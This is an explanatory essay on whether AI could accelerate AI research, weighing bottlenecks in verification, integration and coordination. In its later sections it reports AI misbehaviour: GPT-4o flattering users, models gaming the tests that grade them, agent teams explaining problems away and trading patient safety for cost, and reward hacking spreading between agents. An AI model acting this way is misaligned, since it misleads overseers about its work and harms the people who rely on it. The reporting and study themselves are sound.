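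Steve Newman, a software engineer, made a related argument in 2023 with a parable about a manufacturer that spends its profits on better methods, earns more, and reinvests until it makes everything on Earth. No real company has done this, because a dollar spent on research eventually returns less than a dollar. Newman guessed that human-level AI might multiply the research workforce about a hundredfold, but that the new researchers would have too little computing power to test their ideas. He claimed only that the feedback might fade.

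One reader replied that a single company does a tiny share of the world's research, so its competitors soon catch up. Humanity as a whole did keep reinvesting in research, and got centuries of exponential growth. An OpenAI employee expected that colleagues with access to AI as good as they were at everything and 100 times as fast would make progress about 10 times as fast. That estimate also implies a bottleneck, since a hundredfold gain in thinking speed yields only a tenfold gain in progress. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the bottleneck would slow progress.

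Newman also suggested tracking how advanced AI's work is. In 2023, that work seemed to be little more than routine coding. AI now leads about a quarter of the research and development work at Anthropic, so its work has become much more advanced in three years.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Tracing how a single idea gets into one shows where AI research resembles older kinds of engineering.

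| Step | What researchers do | Where it can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Choose a change to the data, the design or the training method | Judging which ideas deserve a test |
| Small experiment | Train small models with and without the change | Verification: the result may not hold at full size |
| Combination | Put the changes that worked into one training plan | Integration: changes can interfere with each other |
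| Large training run | Train the full-size model for weeks or months | A serial step that needs scarce chips |
| Later training | Teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools | Integration: improving one ability can harm another |
| Evaluation | Test the model's abilities and safety | Verification: tests miss things, and models can game them |
| Release | Give customers access and watch for problems | Coordination with safety staff, customers and governments |

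Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies discussed these steps in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They imagined a company in which 30 AI copies did each employee's job, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much labor, but they guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast.

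By Amdahl's law, the low guess implies that extra labor can't shorten about half of the time research now takes. For the high guess, that share is about a twentieth. The interviewers found these five people through their own professional networks and interviewed them before coding agents were any good, so the researchers' reasons are more useful than their numbers.

The researchers expected AI to help most with small experiments, where writing the code is most of the cost. But some methods work only on large models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. A company that tested the method only on small models might have abandoned it.

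Combining changes gets harder as their number grows. Suppose 40 changes have each helped in small experiments, and any two of them have a 1% chance of interfering with each other. There are 780 pairs, so a company that combines them all can expect about eight conflicts. If AI doubles the number of changes to 80, there are 3,160 pairs and about 32 expected conflicts. Adding the changes in two batches makes each conflict easier to trace, but it doesn't lower the total.

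The large training run mostly tests whether the plan works at full size. The researchers said bugs rarely waste much time at this stage, because engineers usually find them in smaller runs first. But one researcher said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

Nathan Lambert described later training as messy in *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. Companies add new abilities gradually by training many intermediate versions of a model and sometimes merging them. The effects can be hard to predict. When Lambert and colleagues trained the open model Tülu 3, a small set of examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics and reasoning.

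The surprises can also be bad. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said afterward that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem, which would make it a failure of integration. Verification missed the problem too. Automated tests and early trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

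Coordination can cause delays at every step, because teams compete for chips and someone has to decide which changes go into the next model. One of the five researchers thought communication significantly slowed AI companies, partly because information has to pass through executives.

The second premise therefore holds up well. In one respect, integration is even harder in AI research than in chip design. A chip designer can finish a block, specify how it connects to the others, and reuse it for years. No such specification limits the effects of a new set of training data, which can change everything the model does.

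### What aircraft makers don't have

AI companies also have several advantages over aircraft makers. For example, they can use a new model in their own research without needing anything like an airworthiness certificate.

AI researchers can run hundreds of cheap, small trials at once. Aircraft engineers test scale models in wind tunnels, but they can't try out a hundred new ejection seats in an afternoon. An AI company can also copy its agents, though the chips running the extra copies then can't be used for experiments.

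AI research can progress without a finished product. A method that makes training 10% cheaper helps with the next experiment as soon as it works, whereas a half-built aircraft is useless. Engineers can also replace an AI model everywhere at once, while fixing each fault in the F-35 meant changing hundreds of jets. An AI company that integrates its work badly may release a poor model and still learn a lot that speeds up the next one.

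These advantages mostly reduce the effects of slow integration and release checks. They help less with testing an idea at full size, which still takes chips and time. AI research also has the disadvantage that a company that wants a more intelligent model has to decide how it would recognize one, whereas the Air Force can write down what a trainer aircraft must do.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

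The third premise is that AI will not relieve these bottlenecks fast enough. Mathematics is the best place to see what happens to verification, because a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved by AI, sometimes working with people, in six months of 2026. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of these problems.

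*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

The model therefore produced one result for about every eleven problems it tried. If each failure cost as much as a success, each result cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000. A low success rate is affordable when attempts are cheap and someone can quickly reject the failures. If each attempt had required a $1 million training experiment, each result would have cost almost $11 million at the same success rate.

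People still had to do some of the checking. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and chip engineers have the same difficulty with formal verification. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched the original problems for the collection, though reading a statement is usually much less work than checking a whole proof. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, together less than 5% of the results.

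Mathematicians also want to understand what they prove, and understanding may not speed up as easily. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) imagined, but did not predict, a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and yet mathematical progress stalls. If progress means that people understand more, their reading time could become the bottleneck when AI writes most of the papers.

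### Can a computer check AI research?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks AI research will follow mathematics and may even suit AI better. Mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a method makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and doesn't need to understand why. Patel also cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by connecting existing ideas. AI is very good at making such connections.

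Critics replied that a company first has to choose what to measure. Cindy Wu argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague goal into a score that models can't game. Patel (2026) answered her later in November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, which proposes several scores: how well a model predicts text it has not seen (measured by its loss), how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

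A program could grade several of these objectively, which answers part of the objection well. But a test that is easy to grade can still be expensive to run. Measuring a model's loss takes little time, but someone has to train the model first, and the test with old texts requires training one from scratch. Mathematicians, by contrast, can reject a bad proof without building anything. Lambert adds that although loss is easy to measure, lowering it was not what limited progress in 2025.

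The published research supports both sides. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks by strength the signals that AI systems use to improve, from formal proof checkers down to a model's assessment of its own work. Systems improved most where the signal was strongest. Training models on their own output worked for code and mathematics but gave worse results where nobody could check the answers. Even with a perfect checker, someone would still have to choose what is worth checking. The survey can't cover AI companies' unpublished work, which is probably ahead of the published research.

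Open-ended research is the hardest case. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In the paper's first tests, leading AI agents did their own AI research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected those papers. This is good evidence that the agents couldn't yet do a researcher's whole job. It is weaker evidence about how much they can speed up a company, because a company can use a better training method without a publishable paper about it.

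Stronger models could also make verification harder by getting better at exploiting flaws in the tests used to grade them. If a model raises its score this way, researchers may build on an improvement that doesn't exist and have to redo that work later. A company that tests ten times as many ideas also gives its models ten times as many chances to find such a flaw.

So AI very quickly reduces the burden of verification where a program can easily check the answer. Much of AI engineering is like that, including making code run faster and finding bugs. It takes much longer to find out whether a change will still help in the largest model, or whether a model has become wiser or only better at the test.

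### Can teams of agents coordinate?

Companies can copy agents instantly, but they still have to organize them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams on the same jobs. In one job, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection.

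The experiment measured which of two goals the agents would sacrifice. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average, but catching that many cases in the test group would have cost at least $1,445 a patient.

Teams of agents sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent, but with two less capable models the gap was only about 1 and 5 points. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the models tested. So better models had not solved the problem, and tests of a single agent would not have predicted it.

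Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. An agent that has to write one module may never run the whole program on real data. Agents in teams were also more likely to ignore a problem or explain it away, even one they would have fixed when working alone. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter through a similar integration failure.

Neither group chats nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole system, with the power to change any module. The fastest carmakers of the 1980s also put one powerful manager in charge of the whole car. The study measured safety rather than speed, and an AI company can adopt this remedy in an afternoon. It is therefore better evidence that agent teams need good organization than that coordination will hold them back for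 long.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work, can spread between agents. This problem may be harder to fix. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat gave little protection. Some of the tasks had faulty or contradictory tests that no program could pass without cheating, so the experiments partly encouraged it.

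In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread among agents through the team's shared record of its work. Such a record should be one of agents' main advantages over people. But if one of a thousand agents trying to improve a model finds a way to fool the test, the others may copy it before anyone notices, and many results will be wrong in the same way.

Neither study shows how much faster a thousand agents finish a research project than ten do. Trammell's proposed experiment with larger and larger groups would measure that directly.

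### Who accepts which premise?

Kapoor and colleagues accept that bottlenecks will persist, but their main claim is about society rather than AI companies. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and think people and organizations will determine how quickly it affects society. AI might find new drugs much faster, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Having found such a bottleneck, they would then ask whether trials could be made faster too. Their view is compatible with very fast AI research, although they doubt AI can yet do the open-ended part of that research.

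Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts a version of the third premise that is more about chips and data than about coordination. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate moderated by Patel (2026), Erdil doubted that better AI could keep getting far more progress out of a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would do this within three years and that it would lead to an explosion, and put the median date for full automation at 2040. Researchers verify their ideas through experiments, so Erdil's claim is partly about verification.

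Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed and put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that remaining weaknesses, such as AI's need for so much data, would then disappear fairly quickly. Both agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that either one calls for a serious plan.

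In the 2025 essay, Lambert accepted all the premises that concern AI research. Lambert expected research to get easier and faster, but not 100 times as fast, because research depends on intuition about data and on scarce chips, which companies would mostly use for fairly predictable gains. Lambert also cited the puzzle of why AI had made no discoveries despite having read so much. That part of the case is out of date, because AI has since made hundreds of discoveries in mathematics.

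A reader's detailed reply to Lambert pointed out that the forecast of very fast progress already assumed that AI research is messy. In that forecast, AI that could only write code would speed up research about fivefold, though the reader thought threefold was more likely. The larger gains would come only after AI could do the messy parts better than people. To rule out those gains, Lambert would have to show that AI can't learn to do the messy parts soon, not just that they are messy.

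Patel rejects the third premise. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Patel admits that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, but thinks it only needs to be very good at AI research, because that research would fix its other weaknesses.

Patel and Lambert agree that data matters a lot, but they disagree about what kind of work it takes to improve it. Patel paid for a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate artificial examples. Patel considers this ordinary machine-learning work that AI can learn to do. Lambert thinks good data comes from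 looking closely at examples, following hunches and sometimes getting lucky, as with Tülu 3. If agents can improve training data without people choosing the examples or the tests, Lambert's argument is much weaker.
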